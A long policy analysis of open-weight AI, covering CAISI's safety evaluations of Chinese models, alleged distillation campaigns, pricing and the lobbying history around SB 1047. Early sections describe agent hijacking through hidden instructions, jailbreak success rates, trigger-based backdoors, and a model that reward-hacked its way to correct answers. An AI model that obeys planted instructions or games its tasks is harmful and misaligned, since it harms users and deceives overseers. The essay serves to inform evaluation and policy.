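CAISI's evaluations are the main public evidence on whether Chinese models are less safe to use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first, from September 2025. In it the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, says the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI has since examined several newer models:

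| Model and date of published results | Capability | Security, safeguards and censorship | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions; with a common jailbreak it answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% | NIST |
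| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 40.0% on a set of hacking puzzles, against 73.5% for GPT-5; slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics test | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | No results published | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | No public hijacking attack succeeded; the model never refused to help build an exploit | CAISI |
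| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models | Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks | UK AISI and CAISI |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. Agent hijacking, as CAISI defines it, exploits models that carry out tasks for a user, such as sorting email. An attacker hides instructions in a message or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In the DeepSeek tests, hijacked models sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in a simulated environment.

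CAISI estimates how far a model lags behind American models from its results on a set of test questions. It assumes that the chance that a model solves a question is σ(c − d), where c is the model's capability, d is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the values of c and d that best fit all the results, then looks for the American model with a similar c. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

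Results for one Chinese model don't carry over to the others. The finding about DeepSeek and hijacking was alarming, but nine months later GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public attacks that CAISI tried. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models in the comparison, though not as long as American closed ones. Prices have changed too. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average, but V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven tests. The DeepSeek results are now a weak basis for a rule that covers every Chinese model.

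The jailbreak scores also matter less for open-weight models than they seem to. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises DeepSeek because users can alter its safety mechanisms, but users can do this with any open-weight model. CAISI treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Running a Chinese model on one's own servers

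Many American companies say they avoid the risks by downloading a Chinese model and running it themselves. Whether this works depends on the risk, and in public debate people often confuse data leakage, hidden behaviour and insecure code.

Data leakage is the easiest to prevent. DeepSeek's own app sends every question to DeepSeek, but someone who runs the weights on a private server sends nothing, because weights cannot open a network connection by themselves. There are two exceptions. The first is that some model file formats can contain program code, which runs when a user loads the file. DoorDash told the committees that it accepts only secure formats and checks each file's digital fingerprint, which Uren takes as a sign that companies are handling the problem sensibly. The second is that a model with access to email or the web can send data out if an attacker hijacks it. This can happen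 to a model from any country, so the company using it needs to limit what it can reach.

Running a model on private servers doesn't remove hidden behaviour, because the behaviour is part of the weights. Censorship is the best documented example. The DeepSeek evaluation used locally run weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and the models still repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones. A tester could easily miss the censorship, since someone who questioned Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have seen little of it.

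Officials worry more about a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a date or a company's name. The House committees rightly warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such behaviour, because a tester would have to guess the trigger. But none of CAISI's headline findings on DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM is a deliberate backdoor. Uren calls this part of the committees' case "a bit handwavy", since the same uncertainty applies to any AI system.

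The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in some tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), but this behaviour looks unplanned. Colville attributes similar conduct in American and Chinese models to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a task without doing it as intended. This is a reason to supervise the model closely, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

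Insecure code is a separate problem, because code written on a private server eventually runs somewhere else. A model could introduce a flaw by accident or, in the worst case, on purpose. CAISI's software tests of GLM-5.2 measure whether programs work, which is little evidence of whether they are safe. A fair test would give Chinese and American models the same ordinary programming tasks and compare the flaws in their code. In the meantime, a company can review and test a model's code as it would a new employee's. That would catch many accidental flaws but might miss a well-hidden deliberate one.

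If a company takes these precautions, the main remaining argument against running a Chinese model on a private server is that nobody can rule out hidden behaviour. That might justify keeping such models out of weapons systems or power grids, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a delivery company from using one to sort customer complaints.

### Stopping the copying of American models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. Where it can check the answers, for instance by running code, it discards the wrong ones. It then trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights so that it gives the teacher's answers a higher probability. If the answer to a question x consists of the word fragments y₁, y₂ and so on,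 training minimizes −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the student gives to each next fragment.

Training a student model on a teacher model's answers saves a great deal of computation. To teach a model to reason, a frontier developer has it attempt hard problems many times and reinforces the attempts that succeed, while the student starts from finished solutions. The teacher also runs on the American company's chips, so a Chinese developer with few chips of its own can in effect rent some by paying for a subscription.

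Distillation has limits, however. A teacher model cannot provide correct solutions to problems it cannot solve, and its answers cover only the questions it was asked. By the time the student is ready, the American laboratory may have a stronger model. A developer can still surpass a teacher on some tasks by combining several teachers, keeping only their best answers and then letting the student learn by trial and error, but that last stage again takes many chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyber exploits, which is plausible, but a shortage of chips could have the same effect on its own.

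Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities in this way. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that the six companies took billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say that the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from, that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions, and that software switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

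Three government agencies have more authority than a competitor with a complaint, but outsiders can't easily check the reported number of requests because the American laboratories hold the records. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies list models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions, or combined several campaigns in one list.

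The agencies also describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but the volume they give, a few billion tokens from Claude or GPT, doesn't establish this. The main stage of training a large model uses trillions of tokens, so a few billion could be only a small part of the total. They could still matter a lot in the later stages, where a model learns to reason and write software. The agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring such data is better supported.

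Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told Fox Business in July that the administration supports open-source models but could impose sanctions on foreign companies that steal from American ones, according to PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over 'IP Theft' by Chinese AI Labs* (2026). The next day, according to Güldoğan's *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (2026), he wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and mentioned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Z.ai was already on that list when it published GLM-5.3.

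Bessent also said that people had found "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. Such traces are suggestive, but the internet contains a lot of text written by American models, so a developer could pick them up without querying Claude. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has also objected to the principle, saying it is ironic that AI companies claim a right to train on public data and then restrict others from training on their outputs.

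Penalties for distillation would apply equally to a Chinese company that kept its weights secret. American laboratories can also defend themselves against distillation without restricting open weights. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions, which include stricter identity checks, less detailed reasoning in answers and silently moving suspected accounts to weaker models. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

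These defences work only while the model being distilled stays on the laboratory's servers. One of the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. Anyone can query a downloaded model without an account, so officials who wanted to end distillation completely would have to oppose American open releases too.

### The security case for American open models

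Other American officials want American companies to release more open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated American open models as a strategic asset because businesses and researchers abroad could adopt them as a standard. It also gave CAISI the job of looking for security flaws and foreign influence in Chinese models. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

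Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have practical reasons to want open weights. They can run an open-weight model on a network with no internet connection, or on a ship that has lost its link to shore, and no supplier can withdraw it. A closed-model company can install its product on a secure network under contract, but the customer depends on the company's continued consent. Open weights also make a model easier to adapt and test. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, which examines DeepSeek's biases on foreign policy, recommends that national security organisations keep testing the models they use and fine-tune them on material chosen by experts. Open weights let them do both without showing sensitive scenarios to a supplier.

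The House committees accept part of this argument. Their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, because companies will keep choosing Chinese models if no American model is as good for the price. But an American model good enough to replace Kimi or GLM would also be available to the Chinese military. Officials can accept that fairly easily while Chinese developers already publish models of similar strength. They would find it much harder to accept with open models as capable as the best closed ones, and restricting those releases would deny an adversary the most.

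## Who gains and who loses money

How an American company makes money largely determines whether it publishes the open models that some officials want. A company that sells access to a closed model loses sales when a good substitute is free to download. Chipmakers, cloud companies and hosting providers sell what people need to run a model, so they gain when models are cheap. Start-ups that build products on models also want low prices. These interests explain much of the lobbying over open weights, but they are a poor way to predict what any particular company will say.

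### Closed models and the price ceiling

The developer of a closed model decides who sells it and at what price. When a developer publishes weights under a permissive licence, any hosting provider can sell the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. A closed model of similar quality then can't cost much more for long. Dubach (2026) points out in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that this limit on price holds even if most customers never run a model themselves.

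Prices in 2026 moved roughly as this predicts. In April, DeepSeek released V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small closed model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) infers from OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro at the old price. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to each other's cuts, and Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 takes less computation to run than its predecessor. Open models probably explain part of the fall in prices, though it's hard to say how much.

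Closed models have since become the better buy at most prices, according to Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026). Village, a software company, worked out which model was strongest at each of 201 budgets per task. Open-weight models were strongest at 41% of the budgets in June but 3% at the end of October, mainly because OpenAI had released two cheap models. With a wider range of budgets, the October figure rises to 16%. The calculation also leaves out any savings from running a model on one's own hardware. Village suggests that a company with the strongest closed model can distil it into cheaper ones, which rivals' terms of service forbid open developers to do. Closed vendors can apparently compete with free weights, but at lower prices than they would otherwise charge.

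### What a switch costs the vendor

In this example, a company's coding agents process 10 billion tokens a month. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and vendors charge much less for this stored, or cached, text. Woolf puts cached text at 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token expenditure, and the example assumes 96%. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top general model, with Amazon's Ergo, rented from Amazon. The prices come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) and, for Ergo's cached text, Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Cheap U.S. Contender in Amazon Ergo*.

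| Monthly use | Claude Fable 5.2 | Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 billion cached input tokens | $1,920 at $0.20 per million | $288 at $0.03 |
| 300 million new input tokens | $2,400 at $8 | $300 at $1 |
| 100 million output tokens | $4,000 at $40 | $300 at $3 |
| Total | $8,320 | $888 |

The closed model costs about nine times as much. If Anthropic had 1,000 such customers and 20% of them switched, it would lose $1.66 million a month in revenue, but it would also save the cost of serving them. If that cost is 40% of the price (an assumption, since vendors don't publish it), its profit would fall by about $1 million a month.

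Cutting the price to keep those customers could easily cost Anthropic more than losing them, because everyone else would pay less too. A 20% cut would reduce profit by the full $1.66 million. On these assumptions, Anthropic would do better to lose a fifth of its customers than to cut its price by more than 12%. This is one reason for a vendor to keep its best model expensive and also offer a cheaper one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2, but its GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. If OpenAI still charges $0.10 for cached text, as it did for the previous Sol, the same workload would cost $2,560 on Sol. Some customers who leave Fable would therefore probably move to another closed model.

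The comparison also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens and do the job equally well. On Amazon's private software tests, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. If an engineer has to spend $20 worth of time on each failure, Ergo's extra failures add about $4 to the average cost of a task. Ergo costs an average of $1.41 per task, so the model with cheaper tokens could cost more overall for this kind of work. But on the public test DeepSWE, Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 in Amazon's runs, so for some other tasks a customer could save nearly the whole difference in price.

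### What the market data measure

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. R Street, a Washington think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, doesn't identify the test behind the comparison. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from six months earlier, which suggests a somewhat larger gap. Many customers would still accept a model six months behind for a fifth of the price.

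Dawn reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June. Developers who use OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of code, so it is a good place to see how quickly people switch when switching is easy. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calls it a useful view of the market but "not the whole AI economy". Its data exclude people who subscribe to ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from Anthropic and anyone who runs a model on private servers.

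OpenRouter's shares also count tokens, which differ widely in price. A study by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models accounted for about 80% of usage on OpenRouter but 96% of revenue, because they cost six times as much on average, according to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. If the three American companies charged six times as much per token as everyone else on the service, a fall from 55% to 33% of tokens would reduce their share of spending only from about 88% to 75%. This is a rough calculation, since prices have changed and some of their competitors also sell closed models. But it helps to explain how the companies could lose so much of OpenRouter's traffic while enterprise customers kept paying premium prices, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that summer.

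Nagle and Yue also estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models where these offer better value. MIT Sloan reports that running an open model costs 87% less than running a closed one, and that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release. Some of the $25 billion is probably wasted, as supporters of open weights often say, but customers may also be paying for reliability, support or better performance, and switching models takes work.

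### Companies that sell the complement

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. AI models are complements to the chips, servers and electricity needed to run them. If models become cheap, people will use them more and may spend more on that hardware and power, but only if use grows faster than the cost of each use falls. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, a company that routes requests to models, showing that the average cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level by October, while total spending had risen. The number of tokens must therefore have risen to more than 2.3 times its April level.

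Nvidia gains from this growth whenever the new use runs on its chips, whichever company trained the model. Its own open models add to the demand because the companies that run them need hardware. In October, Nvidia released open models that companies can run on their own servers, and the accounting firm EY was already adapting some of them for financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the open letter of July 2026 against restrictions.

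Amazon earns money from both closed and open models. Its Bedrock service rents out closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Chinese open ones, and Amazon has long-term agreements to supply both American companies with computing power, according to StartupCafe's *Amazon lansează un model AI cu parametri deschişi*. Amazon's own model, Ergo, runs on Amazon's chips and gives customers an American alternative to Chinese models. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on Ergo, told CNBC that customers wanted an American option because they were unsure about security, regulation and continued access to foreign models. A limit on Chinese models would remove some products from Bedrock but could make Ergo more popular.

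Smaller hosting providers have less protection. Several often sell the same weights, so they compete on price and speed. A company that mainly hosts Chinese models would lose much of its business under a country-of-origin restriction.

Start-ups buy models as an input. Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in such companies, argue that open models lower the cost of starting a business and reduce dependence on a few large suppliers. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026) they ask the government to consider open models equally in its purchases, fund open research and give start-ups affordable access to computing power. Under the last request, taxpayers would pay part of the cost of training a model. Investors would gain from that, but so might academic researchers, who can't afford to train large models either.

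### Why a developer gives a model away

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up some income, because customers can rent the model from someone else. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) tries to estimate what developers get in return. It assumes that each developer first chooses how open to make its model, and that other companies then choose which model to build on, based on quality (q), openness (O) and price (p). The appeal of model j is roughly Dⱼ = Aqⱼ + βOⱼ + γqⱼOⱼ + αpⱼ, where the other letters measure how much each factor matters. Its share of adoptions is exp(Dⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(Dₖ)), where the sum covers all the models and the 1 stands for the option of using none. Openness also improves the developer's next model, because the developer learns from what other people build, and the better model attracts more users.

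Jamison and Yu estimate from Hugging Face data that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. They conclude that developers expect to recover the rest in later years. That is plausible, but their method assumes that companies chose the most profitable degree of openness, then calculates how valuable the future must be to justify that choice. A company that published weights out of conviction or by mistake would therefore also appear to expect large future profits.

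Chinese developers had more immediate reasons to publish weights. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* explains that they originally did so because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially in Silicon Valley. They also have limited chips. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let companies with more chips serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away. Moonshot's later licence, which requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement, looks like an attempt to collect some of the revenue from hosting.

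Meta has changed its position on open release twice. It makes most of its money from advertising, so giving away Llama models cost it few sales. Jamison and Yu cite Mark Zuckerberg's explanation that free models would expand Meta's market share and build an ecosystem around the company. By June 2026 Meta had stepped back from open release and its main model was closed, but it returned to open release in August. Jamison and Yu also cite Habibi's finding that companies may have less reason to publish a model as its quality approaches the frontier, which could explain both changes. Meta would have expected to sell a leading model, but in July Interconnects ranked its best one sixth among developers, and a company in that position gives up less by publishing. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits others, such as political pressure for American alternatives to Chinese models.

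### How compliance costs affect small developers

Some regulatory costs are about the same for every company. Suppose a law requires tests and documents that cost $1 million a year. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, while a company with $5 billion would spend 0.02%. The large company might welcome the rule if it kept competitors out. Open-weight developers are at a further disadvantage because they earn little from each user, so they have less revenue to cover the cost.

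An exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue would remove most of the disadvantage, because the start-up would pay nothing and a company just above the threshold would spend only 0.2% of its revenue. A threshold based on training computation exempts start-ups that adapt existing models, but the rules can still apply to a small company that spends nearly all its money on training one large model. No exemption helps a start-up if the company whose model it uses decides not to publish the next one.

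Rules for buyers can have the same effect. In the worked example, a company that switches to Ergo saves about $89,000 a year. If a rule required every company using an open model to spend $100,000 on a security review, switching would no longer save that company money. A company with a hundred times the workload would save $8.9 million a year and could easily afford the review.

Some duties are a problem for open-weight developers of any size. Ramaswamy and Perault object that SB 1047, a failed California bill, would have required developers to monitor and control what others did with their models, which no developer can do once it has published the weights.

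### Do open weights discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on strategy for OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that open-weight models slow AI progress. In a post on Kimi K3, reproduced in full by onusoz (2026), he called them "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", or capital spending. Interconnects agrees, and explains that good open models reduce closed laboratories' profit margins, which leaves them less money for the next model. Investors also expect lower profits in the long run and become less willing to fund these laboratories. Ball thinks this could end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, which he calls "full AI communism".

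In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply to Ball on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) notes that Linux copied many functions of Windows for free, yet investment moved to other products, and Android and much of the cloud computing industry grew on top of Linux. He also thinks Ball's argument undermines itself. If customers will pay extra for frontier models, free substitutes are little threat, and if they won't, they have decided that the frontier isn't worth the price.

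Stout's second argument leaves out how long a developer's lead lasts. Customers may pay a large premium for a frontier model, but only until an open model catches up. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month in profit while it leads, and nothing afterward. An eight-month lead brings in $4 billion, which covers the training cost, but a four-month lead brings in only $2 billion, even though customers value the model just as much each month. Interconnects estimates that Kimi K3 cut open models' lag from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, so Ball's concern is reasonable. The example overstates the loss, because customers don't all leave on the day an open model catches up.

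The Linux comparison is also weaker than it looks, because companies could share the work of improving Linux a little at a time, while a frontier model requires one organisation to spend a great deal before it has anything to sell. Still, open models had not deterred investors by the spring of 2026. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May, more than a year after DeepSeek published R1 but two months before Kimi K3 came out.

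Even if Ball is right about investment, it doesn't follow that governments should restrict open weights. Interconnects describes the slowdown as good for society because it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities and leaves a few companies with less power. Someone who worries about misuse could welcome slower progress at the frontier and still regret that open models spread existing capabilities faster. Ball didn't ask for a ban, and wrote that he might accept open models as risky as Kimi K3.

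Stout gives more weight to the complaint that Chinese companies are dumping, or selling abroad below cost to damage competitors. But he points out that predatory pricing usually pays only if the seller can raise prices later. That would be difficult for a company whose old models remain free to download, though it could keep future models closed or charge for them. Stout also warns that a ban would protect a small group of American companies from competition.

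### What companies have asked for, and what it proves

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared DeepSeek to Huawei and warned against using DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure. The passage on banning Chinese models is in a list of possible security requirements for data centres in allied countries, and it covers models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". This is narrower than TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*. OpenAI also called the choice between open and closed AI a false one and wanted American open models to be readily available abroad.

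OpenAI also asked for protection from state laws, which it said were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. That doesn't fit the common suspicion that large developers want regulation because only they can afford it. Anthropic, which sells similar products, has supported state laws and proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google signed the open letter against restrictions on open weights, and Anthropic declined, although all three depend on closed models.

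A financial interest doesn't show that an argument is insincere. People often join a company because they already share its views, and a company may choose its business model to fit those views. A financial interest also doesn't make an argument wrong. Amodei's point about vaccines is true whoever profits from it. Economists call alliances between people who profit from a rule and people who support it on principle "bootleggers and Baptists", and the principled supporters may be right.

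Financial interests are still a reason to check claims that outsiders can't easily verify. Interconnects notes that developers have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do, and competitors to exaggerate the risks. A company can also publish only honest results but omit those that don't help it. Amazon reports that Ergo beats every open model it tested on Amazon's own private tasks, but nobody outside the company can repeat those tests. An independent leaderboard for office automation ranks Ergo second among the open models in Amazon's comparison, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

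## The alliances of 2023 and 2024

The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from the American economist Bruce Yandle, who used it in 1983 to explain why businesses sometimes want costly regulation. *Bootleggers and Baptists* describes laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, which politicians could cite to defend them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they profited when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

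Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win a ban without the Baptists. According to Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), Yandle wrote in 1999 that durable social regulation evolves when "two distinctly different groups" demand it.

For open weights, his theory makes three predictions that could turn out to be false:

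- Companies that sell closed models support a rule if it burdens open-weight competitors more than it burdens them. Companies that publish weights, or invest in businesses that use them, oppose it.
- Closed-model companies become less enthusiastic when lawmakers amend the rule to spare open models.
- A rule is more likely to pass if it has both principled and commercial supporters.

A company's safety arguments don't help test the theory, because the company would make them whether or not it was sincere. Agreement doesn't prove coordination either, since the Baptists and the bootleggers each wanted the law for their own reasons and never had to meet. Joint drafting, shared funding or an agreed lobbying plan would be evidence of a coordinated alliance. Opponents of a rule can also form one. For example, researchers who value openness can join with investors who profit from it.

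### Proposals for licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Later that month Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. In July, researchers from universities and non-profits joined employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind to write *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. In September Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had questioned Meta about Llama in June, published a framework that included an independent body to license sophisticated general-purpose models.

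This seems to fit Yandle's theory well. A licence suits a closed model better than an open one, because the seller of a closed model can correct or withdraw it when the agency objects. Company employees and independent researchers also wrote the paper together, but they did so openly, and the paper isn't evidence that they meant to suppress competition.

Other facts fit less well. Google also sold closed models, but it told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators to a new "Department of AI". OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. That exemption would have covered the open models of 2023. But OpenAI gave up little by proposing it, since those models were well behind its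 own, and a fixed threshold would have begun to apply to open models at about the time they became serious competitors.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to govern them, through corporate lobbying. He warned on X that if their fear campaigns succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear that AI could lead to human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

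Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that governments needed to start discussing very powerful AI before it existed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which makes his position hard to explain as corporate lobbying. LeCun worked for a company that stood to lose from licensing, so anyone who dismissed Altman's view because of his employer would have to dismiss LeCun's too.

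The accusation combines a claim about effects with a claim about motives. Licensing could leave AI in the hands of a few companies even if everyone who proposed it was sincere. By 2024 some critics were relying mainly on the claim about effects. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of California's main AI bill thought it could consolidate power in "a few deep-pocketed tech behemoths" and stifle start-ups and open-source developers. The claim about effects is easier to test because it depends on what a rule requires and who has to pay for it.

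### The federal study of open weights

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Secretary to report on the benefits and risks of publishing the weights of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The order did not restrict open weights. The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, which received 332 public comments, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*.

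NTIA published its conclusions in July 2024. It based them on marginal risk, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency said current evidence was a poor guide to what open models would be able to do, and it did not conclude that they were safe. Even a perfect forecast of their performance would leave the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify, according to the passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

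NTIA (2024) therefore advised the government not to restrict the weights of systems available at the time, and to monitor for new risks. The government would begin by collecting evidence. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says this could include compulsory audits and disclosures as well as voluntary standards. Officials would then assess the evidence against thresholds chosen in advance and decide whether to act, for example by restricting access to a model's weights.

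This plan works only if officials can act before a developer publishes a dangerous model. They could test closed models first and act before open models catch up. But by 2026 that lag was only a few months on some benchmarks. The California bill took almost seven months from introduction to final vote, and it didn't become law. An agency that monitored open models would need to have the legal power to restrict them before it found a reason to use that power.

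The advice is also evidence against a strong version of the capture accusation, in which closed-model companies controlled federal policy in 2024. If they had, NTIA would probably have recommended at least some limit on their open competitors.

### Which models SB 1047 covered

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It applied to both open and closed models, and forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The definition also covers harm on that scale from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it,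 and other similarly grave harms.

The bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of such a model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever paid for that fine-tuning became the responsible developer. From 2027 a state agency could change the computation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

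In 2024, a new model that exceeded one of the bill's two limits, on computation and training cost, would usually have exceeded the other. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price of computation halved, the same model would cost $69 million and the bill would no longer cover it.

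The March version had also covered models that matched the performance of one trained with 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). Removing that test protected small developers who found cheaper ways to train, but the bill could then fail to cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1, already exceeded a threshold in the bill. It mistakenly compared the total computation used to train these models from scratch with the limit for fine-tuning, 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1, well below the limit of 10²⁶ for a new model. The firm's point about future models was better. It cited an estimate that training computation was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, and at that rate Meta's largest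 model would have passed 10²⁶ operations about eight months later.

### Copies outside the developer's control

The bill would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a covered model. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so early critics saw this as a ban on open weights. Wiener replied that the requirement applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz answered on 2 August that the text set this limit for altered copies and other derivatives, but not for the covered model itself.

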